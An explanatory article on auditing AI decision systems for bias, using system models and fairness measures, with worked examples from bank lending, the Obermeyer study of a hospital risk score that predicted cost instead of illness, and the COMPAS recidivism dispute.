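# Using system models to find bias, unfairness and ethical problems in AI

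## System models, fairness measures and audits

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different people and groups, and how to find and correct unjust treatment. Banks, employers, hospitals, courts and online platforms use AI systems to score, rank and filter people. Such a system can be accurate on average and still systematically disadvantage one group. Researchers have developed statistical measures to detect this.

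Most of these measures apply to a single decision or a single predictive model. A person's outcome usually also depends on who heard about the offer, on records that other institutions keep, on several pieces of software, and on the employee who reads the software's output. A system model describes those parts, the flows between them and the surroundings they affect, so that people can reason about how the whole system behaves. Its main use in fairness work is diagnosis. If an employer hires fewer women than men, for example, a system model helps an investigator find the step where the difference arises.

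### A loan application as a system

A woman applies to a bank for a 10,000-dollar loan by filling in an online form and uploading a payslip. One program discards the form if anything is missing. Another fetches her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's past borrowing. A statistical model uses the form and the file to calculate a score that estimates how likely she is to repay. The bank lends to applicants who score well above a cut-off and turns down those well below it, while a loan officer reads and decides the cases in between. Over the following years, the bank records who repays, and its analysts train the next version of the model on those records.

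Each step is a component, a part that someone can test or replace separately. A pipeline is the ordered series of steps from data collection to final decision, and it includes the loan officer as well as the software.

Every system model has a boundary, because the modeller has to decide what to include and what to take as given. The narrowest choice here covers only the scoring model. That leaves out the completeness check and everyone who had no payslip to upload because they work for cash or for several employers. If such people are more common in one ethnic group, the bank can turn that group away at a higher rate even when the scoring model is perfectly fair to the applicants who reach it. A wider boundary might include the advertising that determines who applies, or the history behind the credit file. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) describes mortgage lending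 as a loop in which lenders consult an applicant's FICO score, a standard American credit score, and their decisions then affect the scores that lenders consult next time. A wider boundary requires more data and more cooperation from the bank, and usually more guesswork about parts that nobody measured.

System models come in several forms. A stage map lists the steps in order and counts the people who enter and leave each one. In a causal graph, arrows show which variables influence others, for example from neighbourhood to income and from income to score. A feedback model follows a system over many rounds, where the decisions in one round change the data in the next. A control structure, a tool from safety engineering, shows who directs whom and what information comes back. For example, a risk committee sets the cut-off and receives monthly default figures. When several AI agents work together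 on a decision, a communication graph records which agents send messages to which.

### Fairness measures

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups complete the bank's form. To keep the arithmetic simple, the score is either high or low, and the bank lends to everyone with a high score. Suppose also that we know which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
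| Approved, repays | 48 | 32 |
| Approved, defaults | 12 | 8 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 12 | 18 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 28 | 42 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

Ŷ = 1 means an applicant is approved, Y = 1 means the applicant repays or would have repaid, and S is the score. P is a share within one group. In this notation, the standard measures are as follows.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Result |
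|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | P(Ŷ = 1) | 60/100 = 0.60 | 40/100 = 0.40 | |
| Impact ratio | selection rate of B ÷ selection rate of A | | | 0.67 |
| Demographic parity difference | selection rate of A − selection rate of B | | | 0.20 |
| Equal opportunity | equal P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1), the true positive rate | 48/60 = 0.80 | 32/50 = 0.64 | fails |
| Equalized odds | equal true positive rates and equal P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0), the false positive rate | 0.80 and 12/40 = 0.30 | 0.64 and 8/50 = 0.16 | fails |
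| Calibration, high score | equal P(Y = 1 given S = high) | 48/60 = 0.80 | 32/40 = 0.80 | holds |
| Calibration, low score | equal P(Y = 1 given S = low) | 12/40 = 0.30 | 18/60 = 0.30 | holds |

The bank can point out that a high score means the same thing in both groups, since four in five people with a high score repay. A critic can respond that the bank refuses one in five reliable borrowers in group A and more than one in three in group B. Both are correct. In this example, 60% of group A and 50% of group B are reliable borrowers, and when base rates differ like this, calibration and equalized odds cannot both hold except in special cases. The proof of this grew out of the dispute over the COMPAS recidivism score.

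The measures also require different information. Anyone with the list of decisions can compute a selection rate. Equal opportunity also depends on the number of refused applicants who would have repaid, which a real bank never observes because it did not lend to them.

All these figures depend on where the system boundary is drawn. Suppose that 125 people from group B began an application and 25 of them dropped out because they had no payslip, while nobody in group A dropped out. If the count includes everyone who began the form, group B's selection rate is 40/125, or 0.32, and the impact ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.53, even though the scoring model is the same.

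The usual threshold for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule from American employment law, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Analysts often apply the same threshold in other fields. The bank falls short of it because it would have had to approve 48 people from group B, eight more than it did. Under the guidelines, agencies first examine the selection process as a whole and, if it passes, ask for figures on individual components only in particular circumstances. They will therefore usually miss a disparity at one stage that a later stage cancels.

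The rule's legal standing became much weaker in 2026. On 9 June the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), the part of the US Justice Department that issues legal opinions to other agencies, concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The federal government's personnel office removed its references to the guidelines from 31 July, according to the law firm NTLakis. The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces Title VII, planned to issue a final rescission in November, to take effect in January 2027. However, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns that the opinion does not free employers to stop statistical monitoring. The ratio is also used where the guidelines never applied. *Applied and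 Filtered* (2026), for example, relies on it to audit Barcelona's public employment agency.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) also argues against comparing a single number with a fixed cut-off, because the number is very unstable in small groups. Among five applicants, one decision changes the selection rate by 20 percentage points, and auditors who examine combinations such as older women of one ethnicity soon reach groups of that size. In a very large group, a ratio of 0.85 can reflect a real disparity and still pass the cut-off. Ferrara instead proposes a hypothesis test that adapts to group size, with Bayesian methods where data are scarce. The test leaves the question open when there are too few cases to answer it.

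All of these measures compare groups. Individual fairness instead requires that any two people who are similar for the task have similar chances of each outcome. If D(u, v) is the distance between persons u and v on an agreed scale of similarity, and p(u) is the probability that u is approved, then |p(u) − p(v)| may not exceed D(u, v). The drawback is that somebody has to supply an agreed scale for every task.

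### How fair parts make an unfair whole

A selection process can fail the four-fifths rule even when each of its stages passes. Suppose a process has three successive stages, and half of group A and 45% of group B get through each one, an impact ratio of 0.9 per stage. Of 1,000 people from each group, 500 from A and 450 from B pass the first stage, 250 and about 203 pass the second, and 125 and about 91 pass the third. The ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, which fails. With only two stages it would be 0.81, which passes. If each stage had a ratio of exactly 0.8, the minimum allowed, the ratio after three stages would be 0.51.

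In that example, every stage had a small disparity that an auditor could notice, but a system can also have a disparity when none of its stages does. Suppose every candidate takes two tests and must pass both, and each test passes half of each group. In group A the same people pass both tests, so 50% succeed. In group B the two results are independent, so 25% succeed. An auditor who checked each test separately would find an impact ratio of 1.0 for both, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.5. The groups differ only in how much the two sets of passes overlap, which can't be learned from the results of one test. If candidates needed only one pass, group A would be at a disadvantage instead, with 50% succeeding compared with 75% of group B.

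In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved general results of this kind, mostly for individual fairness. In their central example of online advertising, an advertiser for jobs and an advertiser for household goods compete for one slot on a page. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that Ann and Ben are equally qualified and the jobs advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.8, as fairness requires. The household advertiser bids for Ann with probability 0.6 and for Ben with probability 0.1, since Ann is more likely to be a customer, and it wins whenever both advertisers bid. Ann then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and Ben with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even though each advertiser is fair by the standard of its own task. The proof uses the same products in general form. They proved that for any two tasks with non-trivial similarity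 scales, there are classifiers that are each fair in isolation but violate fairness when they compete, whatever rule the platform uses to break ties.

Repeating one task can do the same. Suppose two colleges each admit a strong student with probability 0.5 and a weak one with probability 0.01, a difference of 0.49 that their similarity scale permits. The chance of at least one offer is then 0.75 for the strong student and about 0.02 for the weak one, so the gap has grown to 0.73. More applications eventually narrow the gap. With admission chances of 0.5 and 0.1, it is wider than the original 0.4 for two to eight applications and narrower from nine onwards, when both students become likely to get in somewhere. Dwork and Ilvento expect a real student to send about five or ten applications, so the wider gap could occur in practice.

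These existence results prove that a system built from fair parts can be unfair, but they don't establish how often this happens in practice. Dwork and Ilvento argue that the advertising case is common, and cite field studies in which job advertisements meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unequally because other advertisers paid more for women's attention.

However, a group measure can also flag a change that most people would welcome, as in an example from Dwork and Ilvento. Half of group A has a 50% chance of approval and the other half has a 100% chance, while everyone in group B has a 75% chance, so the group averages are equal. If each person gets two attempts and needs only one success, the averages rise to 87.5% for A and 93.75% for B, so parity fails. Yet the differences between individuals' chances have all shrunk, and Dwork and Ilvento treat the case as a technicality.

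A measure of parity between the sexes can also miss unfairness among women. Suppose the jobs advertiser notices that it reaches too few women and raises its bids for all of them. It then reaches more women without small children, which restores parity between the sexes. New mothers still see no job advertisements, because the household advertiser values them most and outbids everyone else. The jobs advertiser is unlikely to discover this from its own data, since employment records seldom include parental status and in some places the law forbids collecting it.

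Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately cannot reliably show whether the whole system is fair or unfair. Even parts that look unfair can be combined into a fair system. One of their repairs, for the advertising slot, is for the platform to draw one task by lottery and then run that task's classifier. Competitors then no longer distort each other's results, but fewer advertisements appear.

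### Pipelines in which people drop out

In hiring and lending, unlike in the college example, a person who fails an early stage never reaches the next. Bower and colleagues had studied this case a year earlier, using equal opportunity as the fairness measure. Among qualified people, the chance of being hired equals the chance of getting an interview times the chance of getting an offer after the interview. If a company measures both stages among qualified people, the ratio between two groups' hiring rates is the product of their ratios at each stage, so fair stages do make a fair pipeline.

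The condition is stricter than it looks because recruiters usually choose whom to interview by résumé, and a capable person may have a poor one because nobody showed them how to write it. Suppose 90% of the capable applicants in group A have a good résumé, but only 60% of those in group B do. A recruiter who interviews everyone with a good résumé and no one else is fair by the standard of that stage, but rejects 40% of group B's capable applicants and 10% of group A's. An organisation that runs all the stages can impose a common standard, but there may not be one when a software vendor does the filtering and the employer does the hiring.

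Bower and colleagues also work through an example of a company with 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, 20 interviews and two jobs. If the company interviews minority applicants at three times the majority rate, it will interview 15 majority and 5 minority candidates on average. If the interviewers then hire minority candidates at a third of the majority rate, they will hire an average of 1.8 majority and 0.2 minority candidates, in proportion to the applicants. An auditor who checked only the invitations would report favouritism towards the minority, while one who checked only the interviews would report discrimination against it. An auditor who compared only the hires with the applicants would find no disparity.

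Unfairness can become much worse when a later stage compares people with one another. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) considers a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. The company can give similar candidates equal chances of being hired and honestly promote the strongest member of the team. But if it nearly always puts minority recruits on a team with a more qualified majority colleague, their chances of promotion fall sharply. The company may do this out of malice, or as a well-meant policy of giving every minority recruit a mentor. The unfairness in such two-stage pipelines can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, and an auditor who checks each stage separately will miss it. Dwork and colleagues propose designing the first stage so that similar people have similar chances of landing in each kind of team, which protects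 them under a range of promotion rules that the company may adopt later.

Splitting the data by time has the same weakness as splitting the system by stage. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) contains an example that can be restated for the bank. In a month of tight credit, the bank approves 1 of 10 applicants from group A and 1 of 90 from group B. In a generous month, it approves 89 of 90 from group A and 9 of 10 from group B. The demographic parity difference is about 9 percentage points in each month. Over the two months together, however, the bank approves 90 of 100 applicants from group A and 10 of 100 from group B, a difference of 80 points. The monthly reports look tolerable because most of group B applied in the month of tight credit. Whether the bank wronged anyone depends on why that happened, which cannot be determined from approval figures.

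In an ensemble, several models vote on each case. *OxEnsemble* (2025) gives conditions under which fairness that designers enforce on each model carries over to the vote. Roughly, the ensemble has to be confidently right more often than confidently wrong within each group. Designers can check this on data, but only by examining the models together.

### What an auditor can see

An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria, carried out by its owner or an outsider. How much the auditor can find depends heavily on their access to the system.

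An auditor who sees only a system's outputs knows how many people from each group applied and how many succeeded. The auditor can use these counts to calculate selection rates and impact ratios, and New York City's bias audit law for hiring software works at roughly this level of detail. However, the counts don't show where a problem occurs, or whether several problems cancel each other out. *Applied and Filtered* reports no significant gender gap between the people who registered with the Barcelona agency and the people employers hired, but it reports five disparities in the process between registration and hiring.

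Logged decisions add a record of each case, ideally at each stage, and often a label for whether the decision was correct. An auditor can then compute error rates as well as selection rates, and find the stage at which outcomes for two groups begin to diverge. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes such an audit for a content-moderation system. It uses the platform's logged decisions, the correctness labels and some intermediate data, but not the model's weights (its learned numerical settings) or training data, because platforms are often unwilling to share them. An outsider who needs only logs is more likely to be given access.

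Logs also leave out some of the reasons for decisions. The bank's database may record that an officer refused a borderline case, but it probably won't record that a branch manager had told staff to be careful with the self-employed. To learn that, an auditor needs to read internal manuals and correspondence and interview the people who do the work. This evidence can explain a disparity that the logs only locate. Getting it depends on the owner's goodwill. People also tend to describe their work as it should be, so a careful auditor will compare what they say with the logs.

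An auditor who has the code and the data can change one input and rerun the model, or train a different model and compare the two. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case. In 2020 the online lender Upstart agreed to an investigation of its lending model with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the law firm Relman Colfax. The NAACP was concerned about variables tied to education, such as the name of an applicant's college. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in selection rates between Black and white applicants. They then built models on many different subsets of the input variables, measured the disparity each one produced, and found a less discriminatory model with somewhat lower accuracy. The search took so long that Upstart had updated its own model before it was finished.

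The investigators had already ruled out most of the standard technical fixes. Many of those use race to adjust the model or its thresholds, which can be unlawful in lending, whereas the search used race only to evaluate finished models. Black and colleagues accept that reasoning but criticise the method as slow and almost certainly wasteful, because it varied only one stage of the pipeline, the choice of variables. Even with full access to the code, no one could have learned from it how staff act on a score. The four kinds of access are therefore better thought of as complements than as a ranking.

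### Errors of abstraction

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and four co-authors explain why fairness work draws its system boundaries too narrowly. Computer scientists are trained to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else. Selbst and his co-authors argue that much of what matters for fairness is in what this approach leaves out, and they name five traps that fairness work can fall into.

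The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system over which fairness is supposed to hold, as when a bank tests its scoring model but ignores its loan officers. A lender falls into the portability trap when it takes a model built for credit cards in one country and uses it for farm loans in another. The formalism trap is mistaking a formula for the full meaning of fairness, when people also care whether the reasons for a refusal were relevant and whether they can contest it. The ripple effect trap is failing to consider how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. For example, loan officers may stop reading files once a score appears at the top of the page. The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be technical, when a bank might do more good with a shorter application form.

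System models directly address the framing trap, and they can help with ripple effects if the modeller thinks to include them. They don't protect against formalism, because a more detailed diagram is still a formal description, and people still have to argue about which outcomes are just.

Black and colleagues agree that unfairness should be traced to its source in the pipeline, but doubt that agreeing on this achieves much. They surveyed the research literature for usable methods and found that most of it concerned the statistical modelling stage. Little of it addressed whether to build a system at all, how to formulate the problem, how to monitor a system in use, or how the stages interact. They found very few tools that would help a practitioner trace an observed disparity to its likely cause and then choose a suitable remedy.

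They also tried the approach on a class of 37 graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one machine learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on how choices at each stage can cause harm, the students formed teams, picked a field and had half an hour to propose causes and remedies. Many answers went no further than naming "biased data" as the cause and collecting more data as the remedy. A team working on child welfare attributed the harm to Black families to the tool's coarse racial categories (White, Black and Other), though the coarseness could not plausibly have caused that harm. A half-hour exercise with one class is weak evidence about professionals, but the researchers say the results match their experience with public policy practitioners.

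Some of the students had trouble defining their task, before they reached any data. In the team that chose organ transplants, some members defined it as deciding which patients should receive an organ, and others as predicting which patients would receive one at a given hospital. A model trained to make that prediction learns from past allocations, so as it becomes more accurate, it reproduces any unfairness in them more closely.

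## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Health systems in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems rely on software to choose the patients, and by industry estimates they apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the largest products. They did not name it, but the trade publication Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

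They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, even though the software did not use race as an input. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. The students in the transplant exercise made a similar mistake when they confused who should receive an organ with who would receive one.

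### The chain from illness to enrolment

The chain begins with an ill person. Whether they get treated depends on access to care, which includes getting to a clinic, taking time off work and trusting the doctor. The insurer stores the bills for treatment as claims, and the developer trained its model on these claims. The inputs were one year's data on age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The label, which is the quantity a model learns to predict, was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

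The hospital then automatically identified patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary care doctor information from their records and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. They linked each patient's score to insurance claims, which showed spending, and to electronic health records, which showed diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. They measured illness mainly by the number of active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. The linked data let them compare the scores, spending and health of Black and white patients.

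| Comparison | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of active chronic conditions | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Yearly cost at the same number of conditions | $1,801 lower | |
| Yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile of the score | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients costs an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients, so an accurate cost model gives Black patients lower scores. They therefore have to be sicker than white patients to reach the same score. The developer brought this existing spending gap into the score by choosing cost as the label. The hospital applied the same threshold to everyone, which left the disparity in place.

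The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers held specific illnesses constant, so a different mix of diseases does not explain it. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The hospital data can't show why, but the researchers point to earlier work on possible reasons, including transport, competing demands from jobs and childcare, and distrust of the health system. In a trial they also cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

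These figures all come from one hospital, but the pattern also appears in national data. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) looked at the tenth of people with the highest health care costs in a nationally representative survey, and found that the Black people in this group were in worse health than the white people.

### Calibrated for cost but not for illness

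An auditor checking whether the score was calibrated for spending, meaning that equal scores corresponded to equal average costs in both groups, would have passed it, because Black patients at the median and in the top 5% cost only 3 to 4% more than white patients with similar scores. Checking it against illness would have led the auditor to fail it, because Black patients at the threshold for automatic enrolment had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

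These results are consistent. As long as Black patients generate lower costs at a given level of illness, groups of Black and White patients with equal costs can't be equally ill. A more accurate cost model would not remove this bias, and Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health."

A check of selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the software selected them at about 1.6 times the white rate. Under the four-fifths rule, that ratio is no sign of adverse impact on Black patients. But they were much sicker on average, so a score that tracked illness would have selected more of them.

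### Where the 46.5% comes from

The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers estimated this with a simulation. They compared a white patient just above the selection threshold with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally sick.

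The 46.5% is best read as a measure of how large the disparity was. It came from swapping patients, without retraining a model. The swaps relied on each patient's race and on their actual illness during the year, which isn't available to software that selects patients in advance. They also never brought in sicker white patients from below the threshold, so the resulting list is not simply the sickest patients.

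In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in the label they predicted. The labels were total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of active chronic conditions. Each model was trained on two-thirds of the data, without race as an input, and tested on the remaining third. The table shows what share of each outcome belonged to the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

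| Label used for training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions raised the Black share from 14.1% to 26.7%, a large increase but still well short of 46.5%. The new label was also worse for finding expensive patients, with the share of total costs captured falling from 16.5% to 12.1%.

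Later accounts often confuse the two experiments. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, say the rise to 46.5% came from replacing cost with a closer measure of need, and *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* makes the same mistake. The abstract may have contributed to the confusion, because it attributes the increase to "remedying this disparity" without explaining how the disparity would be remedied.

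Some hospitals only have cost data to train on. Removing race from the inputs does not fix the resulting bias, and the score in the study already excluded race. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a warning from Obermeyer's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that a model trained to predict a biased proxy, or stand-in measure, will be biased regardless of its inputs. The choice of inputs can still affect how much harm the proxy does. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compares a simple and a complex model, both trained to predict future costs. The simple model found more high-need patients at every programme size, because the complex one was better at identifying people who would be expensive without being especially ill.

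### Access, and the developer's response

Obermeyer and colleagues had the model's inputs and scores and, most importantly, knew what the developer had trained it to predict. Outsiders rarely get this much access to commercial software. The hospital's health records also gave them a measure of illness that did not depend on spending. With only the scores and the bills, they could have checked whether the scores were calibrated for cost, and would have found little wrong. They did not need the developer's cooperation and had no contact with it until they had finished the analysis. Privacy rules kept them from publishing the patient data, so they released their code and a synthetic dataset instead.

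The developer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the rest of the model and replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess to 7,758 conditions, an 84% reduction. The researchers and the developer planned to build on this in a later version of the product.

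The company was more defensive in public, calling the researchers' conclusion "misleading" in a news report reprinted by the AI Incident Database. It said the cost model was only one of many things meant to guide selection, the most important being the doctor's expertise. On 25 October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. According to Government Technology, they told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

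The study suggests that doctors at this hospital removed little of the score's racial disparity, if any. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from those with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%. The last two figures come from simulations, which could not account for every administrative and personal reason behind enrolment.

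### Who gets diagnosed

A count of chronic conditions may have the same weakness as cost, because a condition usually enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. People who see doctors less often will look healthier than they are. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows this with a model trained to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed a person with diabetes. When checked against a label that also included diabetes detected by blood tests, the model underestimated risk in every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

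This is a weak objection to the finding of bias. Black patients at the hospital made fewer outpatient visits than white patients, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9, so doctors probably missed more of their illnesses, which would make the measured gap too small. Laboratory results and vital signs, which don't require a diagnosis, also support the finding. At the same risk score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

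Measurements also have gaps, because a test has no result unless somebody orders it. Devices can be biased too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin and vary in accuracy across racial groups.

The objection is more serious for the remedy, because a model trained on recorded conditions will still rank undiagnosed patients too low. The 26.7% may therefore underestimate what a better label would produce. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical software before hospitals use it, sets three conditions for a measure of need. It must not be computed from the training label or from the features used to construct that label, a clinician must be able to defend it as tracking need, and it must come from outside the model's data pipeline. Deaths after discharge and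 nurses' severity ratings can qualify. Cost does not qualify as a check on a model that predicts cost, and a count of conditions is doubtful when the model already takes diagnosis codes as inputs. If the verdict depends on which measure is used, the framework calls for an independent measure and does not automatically block the software.

The sickest patients may not be the ones who benefit most from extra nursing. Health systems assume that they are, and predicting patients' costs or illness doesn't test that assumption.

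### Label choice in recent research

Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that the score could be made fairer without becoming less accurate, which weakens one possible defense of the cost label. In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, they used data on 48,784 patients from the same setting. They defined accuracy as the average number of chronic conditions among the patients selected from each group, and unfairness as the difference between the two averages. In one of their seven random splits of the data, the existing score selected Black patients with an average of 6.3 conditions and white patients with 5.1. A model trained to predict illness selected patients with an average of 7.4 conditions in both groups. Overall, the data supported a reduction in unfairness of up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group.

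They could not establish such an improvement when they defined accuracy as expected cost, though their search may have missed a better model. The result still matters legally because, in many settings, American law has allowed a practice with unequal effects if it is necessary for a legitimate purpose and no less discriminatory alternative would serve that purpose. On these figures, a hospital would lose that argument if it said it wanted to reach the sickest patients, but might not if it said it wanted to find the most expensive ones.

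Other researchers are trying to catch bad labels earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (September 2025) compares total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as labels in a subset of 1,024 patients, and reports that a sample this small is enough to identify the least biased one. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts its intended outcomes better than an outcome it should not predict. The auditor first calibrates the score to each outcome, so that differences in how common the outcomes are don't distort the comparison. The model passes only if its expected error is larger for the forbidden outcome than for every acceptable one. In an admissions example, a model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but not when it was race. An auditor of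 the hospital score could use high spending as the forbidden outcome and several measures of serious illness as the acceptable ones.

The industry still uses cost as a measure of success. In October 2025, Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely* reported on a study in which AI models found 41% of high-cost patients, compared with 29% for traditional methods. The AI models also used data about patients' social circumstances, but the main comparison was of how well each method predicted which patients would be expensive.

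## The COMPAS recidivism score and causal models of disparity

The hospital software was unfair because it predicted the wrong outcome. COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Both sides in the dispute over COMPAS checked it against the same outcome but disagreed about whether it was biased. Researchers soon proved that no realistic score could have satisfied both sides. Others have since used causal graphs to work out what causes the racial gap in the scores.

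### The 2016 dispute

The company Northpointe developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, reported that the software made different kinds of mistakes about Black and white defendants.

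ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters got two years of scores through a public records request, kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They treated a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. A false positive is someone with a higher-risk score whom the police did not arrest again in that time. A positive prediction harms the defendant here, whereas in the loan example it helped the applicant.

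| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (share rearrested) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (share of higher-risk people rearrested) | 63% | 59% |

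Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. The reporters also ran a regression that adjusted for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score.

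Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score meant much the same thing in both groups, since about six in ten people who received one went on to reoffend. This property is called predictive parity. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed it on the same data and found that the scores were also roughly calibrated. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was describing the test from the viewpoint of its customers, mainly judges, and that it looked very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal. Some critics objected that a cut-off of 5 was too low. But when the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as higher-risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

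### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. Of the pN people who reoffend, the software correctly flags pN(1 − FNR). Of the (1 − p)N who don't, it wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting the two counts into that ratio and rearranging gives:

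FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and 500 of group A and 400 of group B will reoffend. The software flags 70% of the reoffenders in both groups, and 70% of the people it flags in both groups reoffend. In group A it flags 500 people, 350 correctly and 150 wrongly. Its false positive rate is therefore 150 out of the 500 people who won't reoffend, or 30%. In group B it flags 400 people, 280 correctly and 120 wrongly, so the rate is 120 out of 600, or 20%. The developer could raise group B's rate to 30% by wrongly flagging 60 more people. But then only 280 of the 460 people flagged in group B would reoffend, or 61%, compared with 70% in group A, so a flag would no longer indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in both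 groups.

How much the difference matters depends on what courts do with the score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives a longer penalty to everyone flagged as high risk. The difference in average penalty between Black and white people who don't reoffend is then the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, a policy that added ten months for a higher-risk score would add an average of 2.1 months more to the penalties of Black non-reoffenders than to those of white non-reoffenders. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, in which case a high score can be an advantage.

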